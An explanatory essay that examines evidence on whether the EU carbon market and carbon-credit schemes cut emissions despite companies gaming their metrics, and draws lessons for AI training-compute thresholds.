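# Whether gamed carbon metrics still cut emissions, and what that implies for crude AI compute thresholds

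## What does it mean to game a carbon metric, and why compare it with AI compute?

A carbon metric is a number that stands for greenhouse gas emissions, such as the tonnes of carbon dioxide a power station reports for a year, the grams per kilometre in a car's official papers, or the tonnes a forest project claims to have kept out of the air. Over the past two decades, governments have tied limits, fines and payments to these numbers. Companies have responded partly by cutting emissions and partly by gaming the metrics, which means improving the reported number without making the real improvement it is meant to show.

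A rule can still work when companies game it. Even if a third of a carbon scheme's reported cuts came from tricks, emissions could be lower than they would have been without the scheme, and only evidence can show whether they are. The question now matters for AI policy too, because several governments have chosen a crude measure, the amount of computation used to train a model, to decide which AI models deserve scrutiny. Those laws are at most a few years old, while carbon rules offer a much longer record of how companies respond to a metric when money depends on it.

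### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of the thing its makers care about. Regulators rely on proxies because the real thing is usually too vague to enforce or too expensive to observe. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a law article on rules for new technologies, borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. "Speed Limit 55" is much easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely", but it is over-inclusive, because it catches people who drive safely at 60 miles an hour, and under-inclusive, because it misses people who drive dangerously at 40. Lawmakers accept both errors because a police officer can enforce the limit with a radar gun.

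Regulators seldom observe carbon dioxide emissions directly, even though a tonne of the gas is a physical thing. A plant commonly calculates its emissions from the fuel it burns, and a car maker tests a few vehicles in a laboratory. The reported figure is still a proxy, though a closer one than the speed limit.

The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by steering the money supply, and each tended to target the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked on this at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year. *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) repeats his wording,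 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The most familiar version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Strathern's version is stronger than Goodhart's, which says only that a relationship will "tend to" collapse. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the law's origin reposted on a central-banking blog, describes the 1975 remark as a humorous, throwaway line that rested on "some limited empirical observation". Neither version specifies how far a relationship will collapse, or whether the outcome people cared about improved while the measure became less reliable. Citing the law is therefore not enough to refute a carbon rule. The same account adds that authorities often want to show they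 have met the targets they set, and may be lenient about manipulation so they can claim success.

### Gaming, honest error and drift

A number can part company with reality in several ways, and only one of them involves anybody trying.

Gaming a metric requires someone who gains from a better number, but that person need not lie. For example, in October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. The chip maker Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions, the A800 and H800, in China. A year later, as *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts, the department issued a new rule to stop those sales too.

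In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, each agent inflates the figure by which others will judge it, at a cost that grows with the inflation. If inflating a figure by *a* units costs ½*ca*² and each unit earns the agent *b*, the agent stops at *a* = *b*/*c*, because inflating further would cost more than it earned. A bigger reward therefore leads to more gaming, while anything that makes manipulation more costly, such as a stricter audit, raises *c* and leads to less. A reader of the figures who knows *c* can subtract the expected inflation and recover the truth, but that is a lot to know. Hennessy and Goodhart also point to related work by Frankel and Kartik in which differences between agents leave a bias that no correction removes.

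Honest error is ordinary inaccuracy in measurement and forecasting, such as a meter that reads low or a clerk who applies the wrong factor to a load of coal. Such errors don't systematically favour the company, and across many companies they partly cancel out. They stop cancelling once somebody selects companies by their scores. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write the simplest case as *M* = *G* + noise, where *M* is the proxy and *G* the goal. Whoever picks the companies with the highest *M* picks partly for good performance and partly for luck, so the winners' true performance will on average fall short of their scores. Only a perfect proxy avoids this. A league table of corporate emission cuts would tend to overstate the cuts of the companies at the top, even if every company had reported in good faith.

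Regulators also make honest errors. When the European Union opened its carbon market, the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), in 2005, there was no reliable data on plants' emissions, so the authorities set the first limits from estimates. According to the European Commission, those limits were higher than actual emissions, and the price of a permit to emit fell to zero in 2007.

Drift is slower. The proxy stays accurate as a measurement, but the world changes until the quantity no longer stands for what it once did, without anyone intending it. The clearest example in *The Governance Misspecification Problem* is the limit the United States placed on exports of "supercomputers" in the 1990s to keep them from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. The government defined a supercomputer by its speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS.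 The threshold was 195 MTOPS in 1991. As ordinary computers got faster, the government raised it to 1,500 in 1994, to 7,000 in 1996, to 12,300 in 1999 and, after three changes in 2000, to 85,000. By the late 1990s buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so a limit on any single machine restrained very little. The MTOPS rule stayed in force until 2006, and by the article's account the number had no significant relation to the rule's purpose for nearly seven years.

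These failures often overlap. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives the example of self-reported diets in nutrition research, which are both inaccurate and easy to falsify. A gap between reported and real emissions therefore doesn't prove gaming. The evidence has to show that the gap is in the direction the incentive rewards, or that it appeared when the incentive was introduced. The failures also need different fixes, because better auditing doesn't correct a proxy that has drifted from what it is meant to measure, and moving a threshold doesn't stop a company from falsifying its figures.

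### One report, several realities

Suppose a factory emitted 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide last year and reports 900 tonnes this year, a cut of 100. It saved 70 tonnes by replacing an old furnace and moved the other 30 off its books by sending one job to a workshop that the rule does not cover. The workshop emits those 30 tonnes doing the job, so the real cut is 70 tonnes.

Now suppose the factory kept the old furnace and sent out more work, enough to cut its own emissions by 100 tonnes. If the workshop emits 100 tonnes doing that work, the real cut is 0. If it burns dirtier fuel and emits 130 tonnes, total emissions rise by 30 tonnes, so the real cut is less than 0. The factory reports the same 100-tonne cut in each case.

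People have long worried that a gamed metric can make the original problem worse. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in colonial India who offered a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect the reward, and the country ended up with more snakes than before.

Even without gaming, emissions can fall for reasons unrelated to the rule. Suppose the factory did fit a new furnace that saved the full 100 tonnes, but the managers had ordered it before anyone proposed the rule. The abatement, meaning the real cut in emissions, is 100 tonnes, but the rule caused none of it. To measure a rule's effect, researchers compare what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the rule. They can't observe the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it, for instance from similar plants that the rule did not cover.

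Emissions from the sectors the EU ETS covers have fallen by more than half since 2005, according to the European Commission's *The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*. But Carbon Market Watch (2024), a campaign group, attributes part of the fall to the COVID-19 pandemic and to separate EU laws on renewable energy and energy efficiency.

### Caps, credits and triggers

The damage from gaming a metric depends on how the rule uses it. A rule can limit the measured quantity, pay for it, or use it to decide who the rule covers.

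The best-known form of emissions limit is cap and trade. A government caps the total that a group of plants may emit in a year and issues allowances, each a permit to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. It auctions some allowances and gives others away. Every plant must monitor and report its emissions and hand in enough allowances to cover them, or pay a heavy fine. Plants may trade allowances, which gives each allowance a price. In *Understanding the European Emissions Trading System*, DEHSt, Germany's emissions trading authority, explains that companies gain by investing in cuts wherever avoiding a tonne costs less than buying an allowance. If an allowance costs €70, a plant that can avoid a tonne for €40 will do so and sell its spare allowance to a plant that would have had to spend €120. Total emissions stay the same, and the cut is made where it costs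 less. The government lowers the cap each year. No single plant has to cut its emissions as long as the total stays within the cap, and that can be ensured only if the reports are accurate. If a plant hides one tonne, it frees an allowance that another plant can use to emit a tonne.

A carbon credit is a certificate for one tonne of emissions that somebody has supposedly avoided or removed, and a buyer counts it against its own emissions. The credit depends on a counterfactual, which under a cap matters mainly to researchers judging the scheme afterwards. This condition is called additionality. The Carbon Offset Guide defines an additional project as one that "would not have occurred without the incentive provided by carbon credit revenues". To test for this, somebody has to estimate a baseline, the emissions to expect if the project never went ahead, and the seller earns credits on the difference.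 The UNFCCC's *Application of the requirements of Chapter V.B (Methodologies)*, the United Nations standard for credits under the Paris Agreement, requires a baseline below business as usual, and it defines business as usual by "plausible" benchmarks or scenarios. It is hard to ask for more than plausibility about an event that did not take place, but this leaves a seller a good deal of room to choose a favourable baseline. A bad credit can even raise emissions, because a buyer that would otherwise have cut a tonne may emit it and use the credit instead.

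The last use of a metric is to set a size threshold, a level of some measured quantity above which a rule applies. A threshold works as a trigger when crossing it starts further scrutiny without settling whether the thing in question is safe. Only people close to a trigger have a reason to shade the figure by a few per cent, and their reason is strong because that small change can decide whether the rule applies to them. Mistakes with a trigger also have different consequences. A harmless case above the threshold leads to unnecessary paperwork, while a dangerous case below it may go unexamined. The rule may even create false assurance, in which people assume somebody has checked and pay less attention to real risks because they fall outside the rule.

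### From tonnes to training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Policymakers use it to decide when some AI rules apply. A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 also set training-compute thresholds.

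The comparison with carbon is imperfect because a tonne of carbon dioxide is very nearly the harm itself, while compute is a harmless input that regulators use as a rough sign of what a model might be able to do. A carbon cap succeeds when emissions fall, but a compute threshold can succeed without any developer using less compute, as long as the right models get closer scrutiny. Compute thresholds can also drift out of date, as the MTOPS limits on computing power did.

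Can a carbon rule still leave emissions lower than they would have been without it, even when companies game its metric? If so, can a gamed trigger, such as an AI compute threshold, also do good when it doesn't require the number to fall and whatever stays below it may get no scrutiny at all?

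## Did the EU carbon market cut emissions despite its loopholes?

The EU ETS is a good test of whether a flawed carbon rule can still work, because it had serious loopholes in its first decade and economists have since estimated its effect using several methods. Most of their estimates show that emissions were lower than they would have been without it. The effect was small in the pilot years, 2005 to 2007, and around 10% between 2008 and 2012 for the plants in the scheme. Estimates for later years are larger but less certain.

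### What went wrong in the first decade

Under the original rules, each government drew up a plan that listed its plants and the allowances each would receive, mostly for free. There were no reliable records to check against, so a plant that claimed high past emissions could expect more allowances. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*, note that this encouraged companies to inflate their figures. Governments made this gaming easy, and they also issued too many allowances to protect their own industries. The political scientist Jessica Green (2021), in *Does carbon pricing reduce emissions?*, cites an estimate that allowances in the pilot phase totalled only 0.45% less than the plants would have emitted without the scheme.

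Traders did not know at first that plants had more allowances than they needed. The price of an allowance climbed above €30, then halved in April 2006 when evidence of the surplus emerged (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024, *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*). It fell to zero in 2007 because companies could not carry pilot allowances into 2008, so spare ones would soon be useless. Traders were correctly pricing a real surplus, although the collapse looked like a market failure. The ban on carrying allowances forward made the fall steeper, but it also kept the pilot surplus out of the next phase.

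Free allowances also gave electricity companies windfall profits. Suppose a coal plant emits one tonne for each megawatt-hour it generates, and an allowance for one tonne sells for €20. By using the allowance, the company gives up the €20 it could have earned by selling it, so it adds about €20 to the price of each megawatt-hour and keeps the money, because the allowance was free. This was lax design rather than gaming, because the companies did not manipulate their reported emissions. They still had a reason to cut emissions, since each tonne avoided left them an allowance to sell. Since 2013 most electricity companies have had to buy their allowances.

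Around 2009, criminals used allowances to steal value-added tax (VAT). A trader would buy allowances from another EU country without paying VAT, sell them at home with VAT added, and vanish before passing the tax to the government. Allowances suited the fraud because they exist only in electronic registers and can change hands in minutes. The fraud did not loosen the emissions cap, because each allowance still permitted only one tonne of CO2 equivalent.

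A much more damaging surplus built up after 2008. The financial crisis cut industrial output, which reduced demand for allowances, but governments had already fixed the supply for years ahead. Renewable energy and energy efficiency policies reduced demand further. This time companies could save unused allowances for later, so the surplus accumulated, and for much of the period from 2013 to 2018 an allowance cost about €5. The surplus required no gaming, because the scheme's designers had included no way to adjust supply when demand fell.

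Companies could also hand in carbon credits instead of allowances, including credits from the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations programme for projects in developing countries. Each credit let a plant in Europe emit one tonne above the cap, so a credit that didn't represent a real cut raised global emissions. The EU market's rules were lax in accepting these credits, but any gaming took place at the projects.

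Most of these flaws affected the supply of allowances rather than how emissions were counted. Even when there were surplus allowances, a plant had to hand in an allowance or a credit for every tonne it reported, and since 2008 the penalty for falling short has been €100 a tonne.

### How the EU removed the surplus

The EU's first fix was to postpone the auction of 900 million allowances. This made allowances scarcer for a while, but without another measure they would all have returned to the market by 2020. The lasting fix was the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019.

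The reserve changes how many allowances governments auction. Every year the European Commission counts the allowances in circulation, broadly those that companies hold and have not yet used. If there are too many, governments auction fewer and put the rest in the reserve, and if there are too few, they auction some from the reserve, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026). The annual intake is 24% of the allowances in circulation, according to *EU emissions* by the consultancy Frontier Economics. With 1.5 billion in circulation, governments would hold back 360 million.

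Holding allowances back only delays emissions if companies can use them later, so since 2023 the EU has cancelled allowances when the reserve holds more than a set amount. It has cancelled more than 3 billion so far, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). That is enough to cover about three times what the scheme's factories and power stations emitted in 2024. Companies might never have used some of these allowances, so the full 3 billion can't be counted as avoided emissions. But the cancellations made it less likely that emissions avoided by one company in 2012 would allow another to emit more in 2030.

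In 2026 the EU began to loosen these rules. In October, governments and the European Parliament's negotiators agreed to raise the cancellation threshold from 400 million to 700 million allowances. If the reserve held 1 billion allowances, the EU would cancel 300 million instead of 600 million. Parliament backed the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*.

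The Commission had proposed a much broader revision in July. The cap now falls each year by 4.3% of a fixed baseline, a rate due to rise to 4.4% in 2028. The Commission wants to lower the rate to 3.7% from 2031 to 2035 and 1.7% from 2036 to 2040, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026). The proposal would also halve the reserve's intake rate to 12%. Some industries would keep free allowances until 2038, even though the EU now charges for the carbon in competing imports. Companies could use international credits again from 2036, according to CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026).

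Governments and Parliament still have to negotiate this revision. In November, Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) described a leaked compromise meant to protect industry from rising carbon costs. Environmental groups warned that its concessions on free allowances and international credits could undermine the EU's 2040 climate target.

### How to estimate emissions without the scheme

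Emissions from the sectors in the EU ETS halved between 2005 and 2024, while those from the rest of the economy fell by only 17%, according to the Grantham Research Institute (2026), a climate research centre at the London School of Economics. The gap does not measure the scheme's effect, because factories and power stations differ from cars, homes and farms in many other ways.

*The effect of the EU Emission Trading Scheme on emissions* (Bogachev and Venmans, 2026) makes a closer comparison, between plants in the scheme and similar plants outside it. Some similar plants are outside the scheme because it covers only plants above a certain capacity.

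Emissions data are hard to find for plants outside the EU ETS. The EU's pollution register lists carbon dioxide only for plants that emit more than 100,000 tonnes a year, and the EU ETS covers nearly all of those. France, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Norway also collect figures from much smaller plants, so Bogachev and Venmans used their registers. Companies fill in the registers themselves and could misreport their emissions. However, plants in the EU ETS also have emissions figures checked by an outside auditor, and Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans (2023) found a correlation of 0.989 between the two sets of figures. That is reassuring, although it would not reveal a company that understated both figures by the same proportion.

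Bogachev and Venmans then matched each plant in the scheme with up to three plants outside it, in the same country and with similar emissions between 2003 and 2007. They dropped plants that had no close match. The average plant in the scheme emitted six times as much as the average plant outside it before matching, and less than twice as much afterward.

Suppose two matched plants each emitted 50,000 tonnes a year before 2008. Some years later, the plant in the scheme emits 36,000 tonnes and the plant outside it emits 45,000. The outside plant's 10% fall represents what would have happened anyway, for example because of the recession or better boilers, so the first plant would presumably have emitted 45,000 tonnes without the scheme. The scheme's estimated effect is therefore 36,000/45,000 − 1, or −20%. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it compares the change in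 one group with the change in another.

Bogachev and Venmans did this for all the plants together by fitting an equation. Leaving out the error term, it is:

Emissions*ᵢₜ* = exp(*αᵢ* + *δ꜀ₜ* + *β* × ETS*ᵢ* × Post*ₜ*)

Here *αᵢ* accounts for permanent differences between plants, and *δ꜀ₜ* for anything that affected all plants in country *c* in year *t*. The last term applies only to plants in the scheme, from 2008 onward, so *β* measures how far their emissions diverged from those of other plants. The percentage effect is *e^β* − 1. For 2013 to 2020, the estimate of *β* is −0.204, so emissions were about 18% lower than they would have been without the scheme. The estimated reduction was 12% for 2008 to 2012 and 41% for 2021 to 2023.

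These numbers depend on the assumption that the two groups' emissions would have followed the same path without the scheme. Nobody can prove this, but the groups' emissions moved in similar ways between 2000 and 2005, which supports it.

The 41% estimate is less certain than the Grantham Research Institute's announcement suggested, in which Venmans said that the scheme's effectiveness "can't be overstated". The paper's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 57%. The average effect since 2008 is about 20% when large plants count for more, and 12% when every plant counts equally. With the first weighting, the effect is not statistically significant for any single country, or for France, Norway and the UK combined, so the result seems to depend heavily on the Dutch plants. The announcement's figure of 800 million tonnes saved a year is even less certain, because it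 applies a percentage from a sample of mostly small plants in four countries to the whole scheme.

Bogachev and Venmans regard their estimate as a lower bound. It excludes any cuts from the pilot phase, and their sample has few large plants, where they find larger cuts. They also note that since 2015 governments have introduced policies that burden plants outside the scheme more than those inside it, so the comparison plants are no longer unregulated. These are fair reasons to suspect that the true effect is larger, but they don't narrow the margin of error.

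Carbon Cap Management, a carbon investment firm that benefits when people have confidence in carbon markets, funded the research. Its founder and chief executive, Michael Azlen, is not an author of the paper, but he praised the scheme in the Grantham Research Institute's announcement. LSE also invited him to open an event on the research with a talk on carbon as an asset for investors. The firm's interest is a good reason to check the estimate against work by people with no such interest, but not enough reason to reject it.

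### Do other methods give a similar answer?

Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans had used almost the same method in the same four countries, with data up to 2012, and found an emissions cut of roughly 10%. The two studies share an author and much of their data, so one is only a limited check on the other.

Bayer and Aklin compared sectors inside the scheme with sectors outside it. They estimated common trends from the outside sectors and measured how closely each country's factories and power stations had followed those trends before the scheme began. They then projected that relationship forward to create a "synthetic" version of each country with no carbon market. From 2008 to 2016, actual emissions in the covered sectors averaged 11.5% below this projection, with a confidence interval of 5.4% to 16.9%. This average weights all countries equally, so Malta counts as much as Germany. The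 estimated total reduction was 1.2 billion tonnes, or about 7.5% of the emissions in the scheme.

The researchers also tested how robust the result was. When they applied the method to transport, which the scheme did not cover, they found no cut. They moved the scheme's start date by up to five years in either direction and found no fall at the false dates. Leaving out one country at a time made little difference.

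Colmer and colleagues studied French manufacturers, using official records of the fuel each plant burned. Companies in the scheme cut their emissions by 14% in the pilot phase and 16% in the second phase, compared with similar companies outside it. The cuts accounted for between 28% and 47% of the total fall in industrial emissions over the period.

Their figure for the pilot phase is surprisingly high, because most studies find little or no effect in those years. Companies may have invested before anyone knew about the surplus. Contracts for allowances for use from 2008 also stayed at €15 to €20 while the price of pilot allowances collapsed.

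Electricity companies are harder to study because few comparable power stations operate outside the scheme. The economist Ethan Eslahi explains how he and his colleagues got around this in IESEG's *Has the European carbon market really reduced emissions from the electricity sector?*. They predicted emissions in 24 countries from temperature, electricity demand, fuel prices, and wind and solar output, then compared the predictions with actual emissions. They found no significant effect in the pilot phase, a cut of about 12% from 2008 to 2012, and a cut of about 19% from 2013 to 2020.

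| Study | What represents a world without the scheme | Plants studied | Estimated cut in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayer and Aklin | A projection based on sectors outside the scheme | Factories and power stations in 25 countries | 11.5% (2008–2016) |
| Colmer and colleagues | Similar companies outside the scheme | French manufacturers | 14% (2005–2007), 16% (2008–2012) |
| Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans | Matched plants outside the scheme | Plants in four countries | About 10% (to 2012) |
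| IESEG | A prediction from weather, demand, fuel prices, wind and solar | Power stations in 24 countries | None (2005–2007), 12% (2008–2012), 19% (2013–2020) |
| Bogachev and Venmans | Matched plants outside the scheme | Mostly small plants in four countries | 12% (2008–2012), 18% (2013–2020), 41% (2021–2023) |

Some national studies found no cut in emissions, including Jaraite and Di Maria (2016) in Lithuania. One study of German manufacturers found a cut of about 20%, but a later one found none. In the UK, Calel (2020) found no effect on emissions up to 2012, although companies in the scheme spent 20% to 30% more on research and development and produced 100 to 150 additional low-carbon patents. The effect was evidently uneven, so a result from one country is weak evidence about another.

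### What the reviews conclude

The largest review of carbon pricing studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024), searched 16,748 articles and found 80 that estimated the effect of a carbon tax or carbon market on emissions. These contained 483 estimates covering 21 schemes. On average, a carbon price cut emissions by 10.4% compared with what they would have been without it. For the EU ETS, the average cut was 7.3%, with a confidence interval of 4.0% to 10.5%.

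Averages like these may be too high because of publication bias. Researchers who find no effect have more trouble getting published, or may not try. Small studies make this worse, because a study with little data will usually reach statistical significance only if it overestimates the effect. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found signs of this bias and corrected for it by keeping only the estimates, about 30% of the total, from studies with enough data to detect a real effect reliably. This lowered the average emissions cut across all schemes to 6.8%.

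The correction reduced the average effect by a third but still left a clear cut in emissions, with a confidence interval of 5.6% to 8.1%. The reviewers also judged that 46% of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias from design problems, such as a poorly chosen comparison group. Excluding those studies hardly changed the overall average.

Green reviewed 37 studies three years earlier and was more pessimistic, concluding that carbon pricing had generally cut emissions by between 0% and 2% a year, and the EU ETS by between 0% and 1.5% a year. These annual rates are not directly comparable with the cuts of 5% to 21% that Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found for individual schemes, which are average gaps between actual emissions and what they would have been without carbon pricing. An effect that grows by one percentage point a year, well within Green's range, reaches 8% after eight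 years. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues nonetheless contrast the two sets of figures, and criticise Green for lacking a clear method of combining studies.

Green's conversion to annual rates also makes some results look smaller than they are. Bayer and Aklin calculated that the 1.2 billion tonnes saved were 3.8% of all EU emissions from 2008 to 2016, and Green converts this to roughly 0.5% a year. But 3.8% is already an average over the period. If the EU would otherwise have emitted 100 tonnes in a typical year, it emitted about 96, not 99.5. The 3.8% is also a share of total emissions, including those from cars and homes, which the scheme did not cover.

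Green has a stronger case in questioning whether the cuts were big enough, since a scheme can lower emissions compared with having no scheme and still fall far short of what the climate requires. The UN's climate panel had said that global emissions must fall by 45% between 2010 and 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. Carbon prices had mostly led companies to switch fuels and use energy more efficiently, which would not bring their emissions close to zero.

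### Recession, subsidies and production abroad

The financial crisis began just as the second phase did, so it is the most obvious rival explanation. But a recession also hits plants outside the scheme, so comparing the two groups removes much of its effect. The comparison could still mislead if industries in the scheme suffered more. When Bogachev and Venmans allowed for separate shocks to each industry in each year, their estimate of the average effect for 2008 to 2023 shrank from 22% to 14%. Industry-specific shocks might therefore explain more than a third of the larger estimate, but not the rest. Bayer and Aklin allowed for changes in national income, and the gap they measured kept widening for years after the worst of the crisis.

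Subsidies for wind and solar power also cut emissions, which mainly complicates the studies that include power stations. Studies of manufacturers are less affected, because a subsidised wind farm doesn't change how much gas a factory burns. Bayer and Aklin added renewable electricity to their model and got similar results. The IESEG study included wind and solar output in its counterfactual, which could make the scheme look weaker than it was. A carbon price makes wind farms more profitable, so some may have been built because of the scheme, but the counterfactual includes them all as if they would have existed anyway.

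Production moving abroad would be a more serious problem. If a company closed a furnace in France and imported the same steel from elsewhere, these studies would record a cut while global emissions stayed the same or rose. Colmer and colleagues checked for this in several ways and found that French companies in the scheme did not import more of their materials, choose imports that took more carbon to make, or replace their own fuel with bought electricity. Their output and employment did not fall. They had mostly invested in cleaner equipment, so they emitted less carbon dioxide for each euro of value they produced.

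Bayer and Aklin could not measure emissions abroad, and they treat their estimate as an upper limit on the global effect. But they point out that emissions also fell substantially in electricity generation, which is hard to move to another continent.

Leakage has been a large problem elsewhere. Green cites a study of RGGI, the carbon market for power stations in the northeastern United States, which found that the scheme cut emissions by 8.8 million tonnes a year while emissions in surrounding states rose by 4.5 million. The European evidence is more encouraging, but the French data end in 2012, when manufacturers still got most of their allowances for free. Those free allowances were in one sense a loophole, but they may also have helped keep factories in Europe, so companies may behave differently once they have to pay for every tonne.

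Work could also move to smaller plants in the same country, like the workshop in the earlier example. To limit this problem, Bogachev and Venmans excluded companies with plants both inside and outside the scheme. They also cite French research by Barrows and colleagues (2024), who found that the scheme changed the emissions of companies outside it by less than 1%.

All these methods have weaknesses in their comparison groups. The sectors that Bayer and Aklin used contain no heavy industry, so a slump in manufacturing could be mistaken for an effect of the scheme. Biancalani and colleagues (2024) avoided that problem by using industry in seven countries outside Europe, and found an average cut of 15.4%, but those countries had their own climate policies and economic shocks. The matched studies have the most similar comparison groups, but they leave out most of the largest plants. Such different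 errors are unlikely to have all produced an apparent cut where there was none. They could more easily distort its size, and the evidence for a cut of around 10% by 2012 is much stronger than the evidence for 41% in the 2020s.

### Why a low price can still cut emissions

The price of an EU ETS allowance reflects what it costs to avoid one more tonne of emissions, not how many tonnes companies have avoided. Suppose a group of plants would emit 100 tonnes and the government issues 90 allowances. If the plants can avoid 10 tonnes for €3 a tonne, the price will settle at about €3, and emissions will still fall by 10%. For years, many observers took the low price as proof that the system was failing, but it could mean either that governments issued too many allowances or that companies found cheap ways to need fewer of them.

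Bayer and Aklin add that companies also respond to the price they expect in future. A furnace or power station lasts for decades, so a company that chooses one when allowances cost €5 has to consider what they will cost later. It can also save allowances it doesn't need and sell them when the price rises. Emissions in the scheme kept falling between 2012 and 2018, although an allowance cost less than €10 throughout.

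The pilot phase fits this explanation. Nobody could save its allowances for when prices were higher, and most studies find that it achieved little.

A higher carbon price does not always bring a bigger cut in emissions. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found an average cut of 13.1% in China's regional pilot markets, where allowances cost less than $8, and 7.3% in the EU ETS, where allowances averaged $20. Cuts were probably cheaper to make in China, where companies had faced less climate policy before.

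The price can still matter within a scheme. After the price of EU allowances jumped in 2017, companies that received relatively few free allowances cut their emissions by 7% more than those that received many, according to a 2020 study by De Jonghe and colleagues.

Expectations can cut emissions only while companies believe that the rules will tighten. Bayer and Aklin warn that without strong political commitment, low prices will do little. The 2026 negotiations therefore matter well before the new rules would apply, because a company choosing a furnace today may still be running it in the 2040s.

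## When did gaming leave carbon credits with little meaning?

The EU ETS limits emissions that plants calculate and report, whereas a carbon credit certifies emissions that never happened, which nobody can measure directly. Studies of credited projects have mostly found that sellers received far more credits than they had earned. In the largest synthesis of these studies, only an estimated 16% or so of the credits represented real emission cuts. Some chemical factories made extra waste gas to earn credits for destroying it. But forest and wind projects produced the largest share of the worthless credits, and their developers needed only a generous estimate of the emissions that would have occurred without the project.

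### How does a project earn credits?

A company that wants to build a wind farm in India and sell credits through the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) first chooses a methodology, an approved set of formulas for that kind of project. It then writes a plan that estimates the emissions the farm will avoid and explains why the company could not build it without credits. The Indian government approves the project, and an auditor selected and paid by the company checks the plan. The CDM's Executive Board, a United Nations committee, then registers the project. Once the farm is running, the company records its output, an auditor checks the records, and the board issues one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, as calculated with the formulas.

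Voluntary markets work in much the same way, except that private organisations such as Verra and the Gold Standard write the methodologies and run the registries. Most buyers have no legal duty to cut emissions and use the credits to support public claims, such as that a flight is carbon neutral. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, counted 1.9 billion credits from the main private programmes and another 3.3 billion from the CDM and its sister programme for industrialised countries, Joint Implementation.

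These programmes all calculate credits with some version of the same formula:

Credits = baseline emissions − (project emissions + leakage)

Leakage means emissions that the project pushes elsewhere, for example when loggers leave a protected forest and cut down another one. A developer can measure the project's own emissions, at least roughly, but can only estimate the baseline, which is what emissions would have been without the project.

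A small error in the baseline can cause a large error in the credits. Suppose farmers would have released 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide by clearing a forest, and a project persuades them to release only 900. The project has earned 100 credits. If the developer sets the baseline 10% too high, at 1,100 tonnes, it receives 200. By contrast, a factory in the EU ETS that understated its emissions by 10% would surrender 10% too few allowances.

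Project developers and credit buyers are best placed to notice the error, but they have little reason to complain. The error gives developers more credits to sell, and buyers can meet a legal emissions limit with worthless credits as easily as with good ones.

A project can also earn credits for cuts it would have made anyway, which is a failure of additionality. Probst and colleagues therefore score each project by *A* × *I* ÷ *C*, where *A* is the share of the emissions cut that depended on the credits, *I* is the total cut in tonnes, and *C* is the number of credits issued. A project that received 100 credits and cut emissions by 80 tonnes, half of which it would have cut anyway, scores 40%.

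### Why did factories make more waste gas?

HFC-23 is a waste gas that forms when factories make HCFC-22, a refrigerant. Over 20 years, a tonne of it warms the climate about as much as 12,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*. Factories had no commercial reason to destroy the gas unless a law required them to.

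One example is the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), where nineteen projects earned more than 540 million credits by destroying HFC-23, about a third of the CDM's total supply, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. Destroying the gas cost less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008.

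A factory that makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year might produce 300 tonnes of HFC-23 as a by-product. At 12,000 credits per tonne, destroying all of it earns 3.6 million credits, which sell for €36 million at €10 each. Destroying the gas costs at most €3.6 million, which leaves a profit of at least €32.4 million, or €3,240 for every tonne of refrigerant. If the refrigerant costs less than that to make, the factory can give it away and still make money.

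Now suppose the factory's engineers could cut its HFC-23 waste to 150 tonnes. Without credits they would do so, because the waste gas uses up raw materials. The factory would then release those 150 tonnes, equivalent to 1.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. With credits, the engineers have a reason to leave the waste at 300 tonnes. The factory destroys it all, so its emissions fall by 1.8 million tonnes, but it receives 3.6 million credits. If European companies use those credits to emit 3.6 million tonnes that they would otherwise have avoided, total emissions rise by 1.8 million tonnes.

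Real factories seem to have behaved this way. The CDM's rules barred some from claiming credits in certain periods. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Schneider (2011) found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in those periods than when they could earn credits for destroying it. This is strong evidence of gaming, because the same factory's waste rose and fell with the reward.

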